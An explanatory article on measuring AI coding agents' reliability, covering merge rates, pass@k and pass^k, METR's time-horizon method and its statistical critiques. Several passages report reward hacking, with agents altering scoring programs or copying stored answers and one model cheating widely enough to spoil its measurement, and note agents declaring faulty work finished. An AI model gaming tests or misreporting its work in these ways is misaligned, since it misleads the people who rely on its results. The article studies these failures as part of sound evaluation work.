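# How the measured reliability of AI agents changes software work

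## What it means for an AI agent to complete a task reliably

In software work, an AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools such as a terminal and a code editor, until it reports that a task is done. A developer types a request, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, sometimes for dozens of steps, before it returns a result. That result may be wrong, and running the same agent again on the same request may produce a different one. Reliability covers how often the result is right and how well anyone can predict when it will be.

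The reliability of agents raises three questions for researchers and for teams that use them. The first is how to measure it. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which an agent succeeds half the time. The second is why a steady gain in reliability can look abrupt to users. Part of the reason may be the break-even success rate, above which handing a task to an agent saves time on average. The third is what more reliable agents change in the daily work of writing, checking and maintaining software.

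### The loop and the scaffold

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs inside Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. A program puts the user's request in a prompt with instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the prompt to the model. The model's reply contains either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when a reply contains a message and no tool call. This stopping rule doesn't include a test of the work, so the turn can end with a message that a file is finished even when the file is faulty.

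The program around the model is the scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness". It supplies the tools, passes back their results, manages the loop, and shortens the conversation when it gets too long for the model to take in at once. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to the company's coding agent, lists six steps for the request "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read those files, edit them, and run the tests again.

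Since the model does nothing without its scaffold, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any score as a score for the two working together. The surroundings count as well. When engineers at Microsoft first gave tasks to GitHub's Copilot coding agent in May 2025, the agent's sandbox blocked the downloads that their project needs, so the agent was writing code that it could not compile. They merged 38.1% of the changes from that period on which they reached a decision, and 69% of those that came after they had opened the firewall and begun to write build instructions. (The early group holds two dozen changes at most, and the models improved later too, so the whole gain does not belong to the setup.)

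### From request to merge

In March 2026, Stephen Toub, one of those engineers, published a full account of the experiment at Microsoft. The project is dotnet/runtime, the code underneath Microsoft's .NET programming platform. One small repair to that code shows how a task proceeds from start to finish.

A member of the team found a bug in the code for decoding Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. When the input contained spaces and the output buffer was small, the decoder wrongly reported that the buffer was too short. The developer filed an issue with a reproduction of the bug and a brief remark on its cause, and a few minutes later Toub assigned the issue to the agent. The agent found where the code lacked a condition, added one, wrote a few tests and opened a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can accept or refuse. Reviewers asked for more tests, the agent added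 them, and the maintainers merged the change into the project's shared code.

The developer who had reported the bug later noticed other variants of it, reopened the issue and wrote a second change. The agent's fix was correct and stayed in place, but it dealt only with the case in the issue. The tests passed and the reviewers were satisfied, but part of the underlying problem remained. Whether the agent completed the task depends on what counts as completion, and any reliability figure depends on decisions like this.

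Over ten months the maintainers started 878 such pull requests. By 22 March 2026 they had merged 535 and closed 253, a merge rate of 67.9% among those decided. This rate overstates the agent's success in one respect and understates it in another. People added commits (saved edits) of their own to 280 of the 535 merged changes, and of the 529 with an intact history, only 158 needed no further commits once a person had commented. But 112 of the 253 closed requests expired because nobody had reviewed them for thirty days. When Toub had a language model sort the closed requests by cause, it attributed only 41 to a wrong technical approach.

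In a more recent count across far more projects, Amplifying's *GitHub Copilot*, a third-party tracker, found that developers merged 68.2% of the Copilot agent's pull requests between August and October 2026. That is close to the .NET figure, but agents may still have improved in between. A merge rate depends on the reviewers and the choice of tasks as well as the agents, and people may well hand over harder tasks as agents improve.

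### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

Researchers measure the agent alone by running it many times on the same tasks with the same grader. The success rate is the share of attempts whose result passes the grader. A good grader checks the outcome rather than the agent's closing message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. For code, the grader is usually a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check how the new code behaves.

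In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used unit tests to grade the original Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote short Python functions. It solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt per problem. When it had a hundred attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 70.2% of the problems. The second figure is a pass@k score, which measures the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.

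A high pass@k helps only someone who can pick out a correct attempt. When Chen and colleagues sampled a hundred attempts per problem from a further-trained version of the model, at least one was correct on 77.5% of the problems. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability, without consulting the tests, it was correct on 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% that a single attempt achieved.

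Customers of an airline do not get a hundred attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, therefore proposed the opposite measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"): the probability that all of k attempts at the same task succeed. If an agent solves a given task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

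When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the success rate, p. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero, unless p is 0 or 1.

Nobody knows p, so testers estimate both quantities from a record of n runs, of which c succeeded. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Yao and colleagues give these unbiased estimators, the first of which comes from the 2021 paper:

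pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, C(c, k) of the possible sets of k runs contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. For an agent that succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, there are 120 sets of three runs, of which 35 are all successes and 1 is all failures. So pass^3, the share of sets with only successes, is 29%, and pass@3, the share with at least one success, is 99%.

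Some sources, such as the blog post *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), use a shorter formula for pass^k, (c/n)^k, which gives answers that are too high on average. Suppose that p is one half, so that the true pass^2 is 25%, and that a tester makes two runs. Both fail a quarter of the time, exactly one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. The unbiased formula returns 0, 0 and 100% in those three cases, which averages to 25%. The shorter formula returns 0, 25% and 100%, which averages to 37.5%, because in effect it counts the same successful run twice. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that reusing an old run is no substitute for making a new one. The error is slight with a hundred runs per task, but agent runs cost money and testers often make only a handful.

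### Two agents that both score 50%

Milletarì and Kundu also insist on computing pass^k for each task before averaging over the tasks. Two hypothetical agents show the error that results from averaging first.

An agent with an even chance of solving every task on each attempt has a success rate of 50%. Its chance of succeeding on both of two attempts (pass^2) is 25%, and its chance of succeeding on at least one (pass@2) is 75%. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest also has a success rate of 50%, but its pass^k and pass@k are both 50% for any k. Squaring the overall success rate gives 25% for both agents, which hides this difference.

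An agent with an even chance of completing any task would be very different to work with from one that always completes half its tasks and always fails the other half. The first may fail today at something it did properly yesterday, so a person has to check everything it produces. But its failures are worth retrying, because ten attempts would solve almost any task at least once, and this works well if checking is quick and automatic. Retrying is wasted effort with the second agent, but a developer who has learned which tasks it can do may hand those over with very little checking and do the others by hand. The main criticism of plain success rates in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is that they don't distinguish fixed failures from unpredictable ones, although only fixed failures allow people and agents to divide the work. The paper adds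 that the failing tasks must be identifiable, which matters a good deal in practice. If they look just like the other tasks, the developer can learn which ones fail only by trying them.

Developers can sometimes tell in advance which tasks an agent is likely to fail. The Copilot agent at Microsoft ran on Linux and could not compile or test Windows-only code, so the .NET maintainers usually did not assign it those issues. They had also learned that it did well at removing obsolete code (84.7% merged) and worse at performance work (54.5%). But about 15% of the code-removal attempts were still not merged, and the maintainers could not have predicted which ones from the type of task alone.

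Real agents fall between the two extremes. In *τ-bench*, Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, had a success rate of about 61% on 115 retail tasks and a pass^8 of roughly 25%. If the model had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had always passed or always failed each task, its pass^8 would have been 61%. So the model completed some tasks nearly every time, while its results on many others varied from run to run.

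Progress can also consist mostly of turning occasional successes into regular ones. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 runs on each, and Milletarì and Kundu used it to compare a model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after extra training by trial and reward. The success rate on the banking tasks rose from 48% to 62%. Across the whole benchmark, the gap between the versions was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20. Training seems to have added few new tasks to those the model could do, but it made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes complete, which is much of what a user wants.

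Running each task once would not reveal any of this, because both imaginary agents would score about 50% and there would be no second run to compare. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that published results too often rely only on the success rate from a single run per task.

### How often a person looks

The less closely someone watches an agent, the more reliable it has to be, because errors have longer to build up before a person catches them. Developers now use models in three main ways. The oldest is autocomplete, where the model proposes the next line or two and the developer accepts or ignores them, so a bad suggestion wastes only the moment it takes to read. The second is to supervise one agent. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the developer as directing each turn by prompting the agent, letting it work, checking the result, and prompting it again. A mistake can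 spread through several files before the developer sees it. The third is to leave several agents running in the background. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works alone on a separate branch of the code, and the developer may not look at the work until a finished pull request arrives.

The tools' default settings have moved in the same direction. Claude Code's manual mode asks for permission before every file edit and shell command. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in current versions start instead in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user.

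If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of five separate changes right, and the chances are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. At 99% per change, it does so 95% of the time. Until agents working in the background are that dependable, someone has to read everything they produce, and making code easier to write does not reduce the reading. On a flight in January 2026, Toub of Microsoft started nine pull requests from a phone. Toub estimated that changes of that complexity need 30 to 60 minutes of careful review each, so a few hours on the flight had created five to nine hours of work for colleagues. A week later three of the nine were still open, partly because the reviewers had not got to them. The maintainers eventually merged seven.

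## METR's time horizons: measuring agents by the length of task they can finish

A developer who plans to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know roughly how large a task to give it. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates this with one figure per model, called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

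Time horizons are expressed in hours of work, which mean more to people who have never seen the tasks than a benchmark score of 61% does. They also put models released years apart on one scale, even though no single task would separate them all. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, credit METR's chart of horizons against release dates with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development. That is a lot of influence for an estimate based on a couple of hundred tasks, so METR's method deserves a close look.

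### Timing people and running agents

METR starts from a suite of tasks, which numbered 228 in the version it introduced in January 2026. Most concern software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A short task may involve looking up a fact, which takes a few minutes, while longer ones involve writing a working function or training a classifier. Each task has written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a program that scores the answer as pass or fail.

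METR groups tasks that closely resemble each other into families. It counts about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each, according to a March note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). To stop the large families from dominating, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Next, METR finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people take one hour and four hours, the human time is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, often because too few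 people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the group updates as it measures new models, describes how the staff then test the agents. They try scaffolds on a small set of development tasks and choose one that suits the model. They then launch six independent runs on each task in the full suite, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process. (The March note gives eight runs as typical.) The runs should take about a day in theory, but in practice the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the testing infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair.

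METR spends part of that time looking for reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. For instance, an agent might alter the scoring program or copy a stored answer. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and METR's staff look for others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores.

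The choice of scaffold can affect the measured time horizon. When METR changed its evaluation software, it tested five models on the same tasks in both the old and new systems. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o showed a statistically significant difference in their scores, and both did better in the old system. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold.

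### From pass and fail to a curve

At this point METR has a table of human times and of passes and fails for each agent. It fits a logistic curve, which works with odds instead of probabilities. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% success rate means odds of 4. If t is the human time of a task and P the agent's chance of completing it, METR assumes that the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line as the logarithm of t rises:

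ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log2(t)

The fit chooses α and β for each agent so that the predicted chances match its passes and fails as well as possible. At the 50% horizon, h, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, which means that α = β log2(h). Putting that back into the equation, and writing b for β / ln 2, gives a simpler form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h sets the curve's position and b sets its steepness. When b is large, the agent completes nearly all tasks shorter than its horizon and almost none that are longer. As b gets smaller, the agent's success rate declines more gradually, over a wider range of task lengths.

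The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% success rate needs odds of 4, so (t/h)^b must equal one quarter, and

h80 = h × 4^(−1/b)

For example, METR gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. These two horizons determine the rest of the curve. Their ratio is 137/25, or 5.48, so b is ln 4 / ln 5.48, or about 0.815. The curve predicts success on about 86% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 26% of attempts at 8-hour tasks. Each doubling of the human time divides the odds of success by about 1.76.

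The success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer, both below and above the horizon. GPT-5 had some chance at tasks several times longer than its horizon, but it failed about one attempt in seven at tasks a ninth as long as its horizon. A user who wanted it to succeed four times out of five had to keep to tasks less than a fifth as long as the horizon.

The 80% figure is less of an independent measurement than it looks, because one curve with two parameters produces both horizons. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) points out that when a model gets better at very long tasks but not at short ones, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter and can cross 80% at a shorter task length than before. The model's 80% horizon then falls even though it hasn't become worse at any tasks. METR describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought and would prefer a more flexible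 curve.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

Many teams would want a success rate above 80% before they stopped checking an agent's work. The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, and for GPT-5 at 99% the horizon is 137 × 99^(−1/0.815) minutes, or about half a minute. METR publishes no 99% horizons, apparently because measuring them properly would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is difficult to design half-minute tasks and time people on them accurately.

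Errors in the suite would also matter far more. If one task in fifty has a faulty scoring program that rejects correct answers, the estimate at the 50% level hardly changes, but even a perfect agent would score only 98% and miss the 99% level. And a tester who sees one failure in a hundred runs can't say with any confidence whether the true failure rate is half a percent or three percent.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at about the same pace. That is a guess about growth and does not establish the length of tasks that an agent can complete 99% of the time today.

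### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task, because the work could be split among a thousand people. The long tasks it has in mind are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

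METR measures task length by how long skilled contractors take, and those contractors come to each task without knowing the project. Most professional work relies on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code, and someone who has those may finish in a fraction of the time. METR therefore suggests thinking of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced maintainer of the .NET code at Microsoft might need twenty minutes for the same work (an illustrative figure), and would gain less from handing it to an agent than the horizon suggests.

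An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day of anybody's job, or a certain share of all jobs. METR's tasks come from a few technical fields, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also cleaner than real work, which often involves other people and can seldom be scored by a program. In its first paper, METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its suite, and in later work agents scored substantially lower when people judged the whole output than when automatic tests did.

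Even within the suite, "succeeds half the time" can describe either of the two imaginary agents from the previous section, one with an even chance on every task and the other always completing the same half. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If that pattern held over many more runs, pass^k on these tasks would level off near one third and pass@k near two thirds.

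Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern in data for 26 models. If runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long a task takes a person, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Two tasks that each take a person two hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, and the time horizon averages over that difference.

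### How fast the horizon has doubled

METR introduced the method in a March 2025 paper and reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR fits each model's horizon without using its release date, so the logistic formula doesn't force the horizons to grow steadily. METR also found that an exponential curve fit the growth much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

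The seven-month figure no longer describes recent progress well. In January 2026 METR published a revised task suite, and *Time Horizon 1.1* lists the changes. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 more, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring was faulty or an agent could easily cheat. The total rose from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest.

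The new tasks changed the estimates for old models as well as new ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. The trend became steeper because estimates rose for later models and fell for earlier ones. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024, it dropped from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period from 2019, it stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old figures for the earliest models instead of rerunning them.

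A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of about 3.6 in a year, compared with about 7 at 131 days and about 17 at 89 days. The choice of starting year therefore matters more to a forecast than the choice of suite. METR believes the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. The confidence intervals overlap, and I would put little weight on the exact number of days.

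By October 2026 METR's fit for models since 2023 stood at 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. The figure appears in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that also tabulates the data file behind METR's chart. Four of the later entries, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, show how the two horizons compare:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% interval at 50% | 95% interval at 80% |
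|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 3.3 to 13.6 h | 32 to 132 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h | 90 min | 3.9 to 11.6 h | 52 to 159 min |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 3.1 to 12.8 h | 24 to 109 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 8.5 to 55.1 h | 1.6 to 6.7 h |

The intervals for the first three models overlap so much that their order means very little. Claude Mythos Preview stands apart, but its 50% and 80% horizons differ greatly in practice. A team that accepts a 50% chance of success could give it tasks that take a human two days, while a team that wants an 80% chance would have to stop at tasks of about three hours. In the table, the 50% horizon is four to six and a half times as long as the 80% horizon, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it was about ten times as long.

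### Running out of long tasks

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task suite. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person that long. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs shorter tasks that the agent mostly completes and longer ones that it mostly fails. Once an agent completes almost every task, the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks, and one more success or failure can move it by many hours.

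Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had described the problem two months earlier in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She did not take the exact estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, because there were few long tasks and their human completion times were more often guesses. The upper end of the model's interval was above sixty hours. An interval that wide still rules out a horizon of one hour, so it is some evidence of progress, but it is of little help in comparing two leading models.

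Cheating made time horizons even harder to measure. METR reported on the leading models of February and March 2026, both public ones and those that companies used only internally. It reviewed the runs on tasks longer than eight hours that its scoring programs had passed, and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR reported on in June, reward hacking was common enough to make the measurement unreliable. The 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

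None of the three ways to score runs that ended in cheating is obviously right. Counting them all as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have done the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which overstates its ability if it cheats mostly where it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures how well the model beats the scoring program. METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The first figure, which counts cheating as failure, is closest to what a team that wants finished work would get, provided that somebody notices the cheating.

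### Longer tasks, and tasks without an answer key

METR replaced the suite again on 20 November 2026. The new version, TH2, accompanies a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase per year.

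The new figure fits the old series reasonably well. A 17-hour horizon in April, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 35 hours in late July and 70 in mid-November, and a 40-hour working week falls between the two. METR has more long tasks than before, but it still hasn't observed people doing most of them. Most human times in TH2 are therefore estimates, as they were for the longest tasks in the earlier suite.

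TH2 also came with a few tasks that no program can score. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its own researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Some newer models did improve. METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These two results seem slightly at odds, but presumably a design can be above the bar without being one that METR would choose to run.

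In another task the models scored philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. METR (2026) had earlier used similar material, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, as one of five tasks when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. Another of the five was a restricted form of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Unlike the speedrun, which is timed, philosophical arguments can be judged only by the opinions of people who have read them.

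Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that tasks of judgment are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR has too few of them to draw a trend yet like the one for software tasks. A plausible cause of the contrast with checkable work is that developers can most easily train models by trial and reward where a program can check whether they succeeded. OpenAI reported a similar contrast in its own employees' tasks that week. Ordinary software work includes both kinds of task. At Microsoft, for example, tests could check the Base64 fix but did not reveal the bug's other variants.

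### How much rests on the human times

Any error in the human times carries over into the time horizons. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises doubts about how METR timed people for its first paper. Participants could drop a task on which they were making no progress, METR mostly cut them off at eight hours, and only successful attempts counted toward the average. These practices would tend to exclude the slowest people and make the recorded times too short. METR suspects the times are too long, because its contractors lack the context that a professional has at work. Both can be right, because the contributor is comparing the recorded times with those of a typical newcomer to the task, while METR is comparing them with those of someone doing their regular job.

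*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on LessWrong in late November, estimates how much such errors matter. METR treats each human time as exactly known. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about four to twenty-three hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

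The trend is much less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are, because the chance of success in the formula depends only on the ratio t/h. If every recorded human time were half the true time, correcting the times would double every horizon but leave the number of days between doublings the same. A percentage error that grows with task length could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be tested with the public data. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

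Another complaint is that the estimates rest on too few tasks. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that the suite then had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. A commenter agreed that the estimates were noisy and could be gamed, but noted that six years of earlier models and similar trends in other datasets also support exponential growth. That seems fair. The criticism weakens claims about a single model more than claims about the overall trend.

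### Is a tenfold rise always the same rise?

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks exactly as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two deserve equal treatment. They refitted the results of 26 models on all 228 tasks with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. In their main model, the log-odds of success are

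ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − βθ

where α represents the model's ability and θ the difficulty of the task for AI. METR's formula in effect assumes that θ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let it follow any smooth curve that never falls, and they let individual tasks and families be easier or harder than their length suggests.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes a few minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small gain in ability, but the next tenfold increase requires a much larger one.

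Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the extra flexibility improved predictions by fitting each version on four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the remaining fifth, in rotation. Their estimates were more accurate than a logistic baseline on all twelve measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The different fits nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the refit changes the early part of the chart more than the recent part. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted rescaled ability estimates in place of the horizons, the points fell almost exactly on METR's own.

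Their baseline uses one steepness, b, for all models, an idea that Alexander Barry had tried in work for METR. The baseline predicted held-out results better than METR's separate curves on eleven of the twelve measures. If b is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction, 4^(−1/b), of the 50% horizon. In METR's published figures, the 50% horizon ranges from about four to about ten times the 80% horizon, and some of that variation may be noise in the fitted slopes. The ratio is therefore not a reliable way to tell which of two models is steadier.

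Nguyen and Fithian also warn against assuming that the straight line continues. The tasks in their data stop at about 30 hours, and longer ones could be unusually easy or hard for AI relative to their length. TH2's working-week horizons are longer than that.

The logistic shape is itself a choice of convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tested models on a public collection of mathematical programming problems and fitted the results with both METR's curve and one in which every extra minute of human time cuts the success rate by the same proportion. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of comparable size. Such agreement supports the horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, but it does not establish how an agent's chances of success decay during a long task.

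## Whether agents fail at a steady rate as tasks get longer

METR's curve gives an agent's chance of success at each task length, but it doesn't describe how the agent comes to fail. In the simplest account, a long task is a series of steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the agent fails each one with probability e, that the failures are independent, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of finishing the task is then

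P = (1 − e)^n

To find the longest task that the agent finishes at a given rate q, set P equal to q and take logarithms:

n = ln(1/q) / (−ln(1 − e)) ≈ ln(1/q) / e

The approximation works because −ln(1 − e) is close to e when e is small. For a 50% success rate, ln(1/q) is 0.69, so an agent that gets one step in a hundred wrong has a horizon of about 69 steps. Halving the error rate to one in two hundred doubles the horizon to about 138 steps. But if a team requires 99% success, the agent with the 1% error rate has a horizon of only one step.

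*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the same formula and uses it to argue that short tests hide progress. A model needs a step accuracy of 50% for a 50% horizon of 1 step, and accuracies of 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% for horizons of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, so progress seems to slow on a test of single steps while the length of task the model can finish keeps doubling.

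The value of a lower step error depends on how often someone checks the work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an engineer who has to check an agent's code every few hours with one who wants the longest task an agent can do at a tolerable error rate. If a check comes every 50 steps, then as the step error falls from 1% to 0.1% and then 0.01%, the chance of reaching the next check without a mistake rises from 61% to 95% and then 99.5%, so the engineer who checks regularly soon has little left to gain. But the 50% horizon keeps growing, from 69 steps to 693 and then about 6,900.

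### Adding up numbers from a dictionary

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that chance would have fallen to 50% only after about 69 turns.

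Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate on individual turns as a conversation went on. To find out why, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was. Very large models stayed nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so length alone was not the problem for them, but inserted errors still lowered their accuracy. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, mistakes included.

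Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If GPT-5's error rate per step were constant, it would be about one in ten thousand.

A coding agent has more ways to go wrong than a model adding numbers, but it can also run its tests, see an error and repair it. Neither the formula nor the scoring in these experiments accounts for such repairs. The experiments show that some models become less accurate per step as a task goes on, and that better models partly overcome the causes.

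### A half-life for agents

Nobody has counted the steps in METR's tasks. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore measured progress through a task in minutes of human time. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task, if it hasn't failed yet, is always the same. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

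S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the human time and h, the 50% horizon, is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily finish two days' work by taking it one day at a time. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also gives every other horizon as a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.322 times as long (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth as long. Ord plotted the formula's curves against METR's results for six agents, and they fitted some agents better than METR's logistic curve and others worse. Ord considered the overall fit about as good, even though the formula has one adjustable number per agent and METR's curve has two, and called for a formal test.

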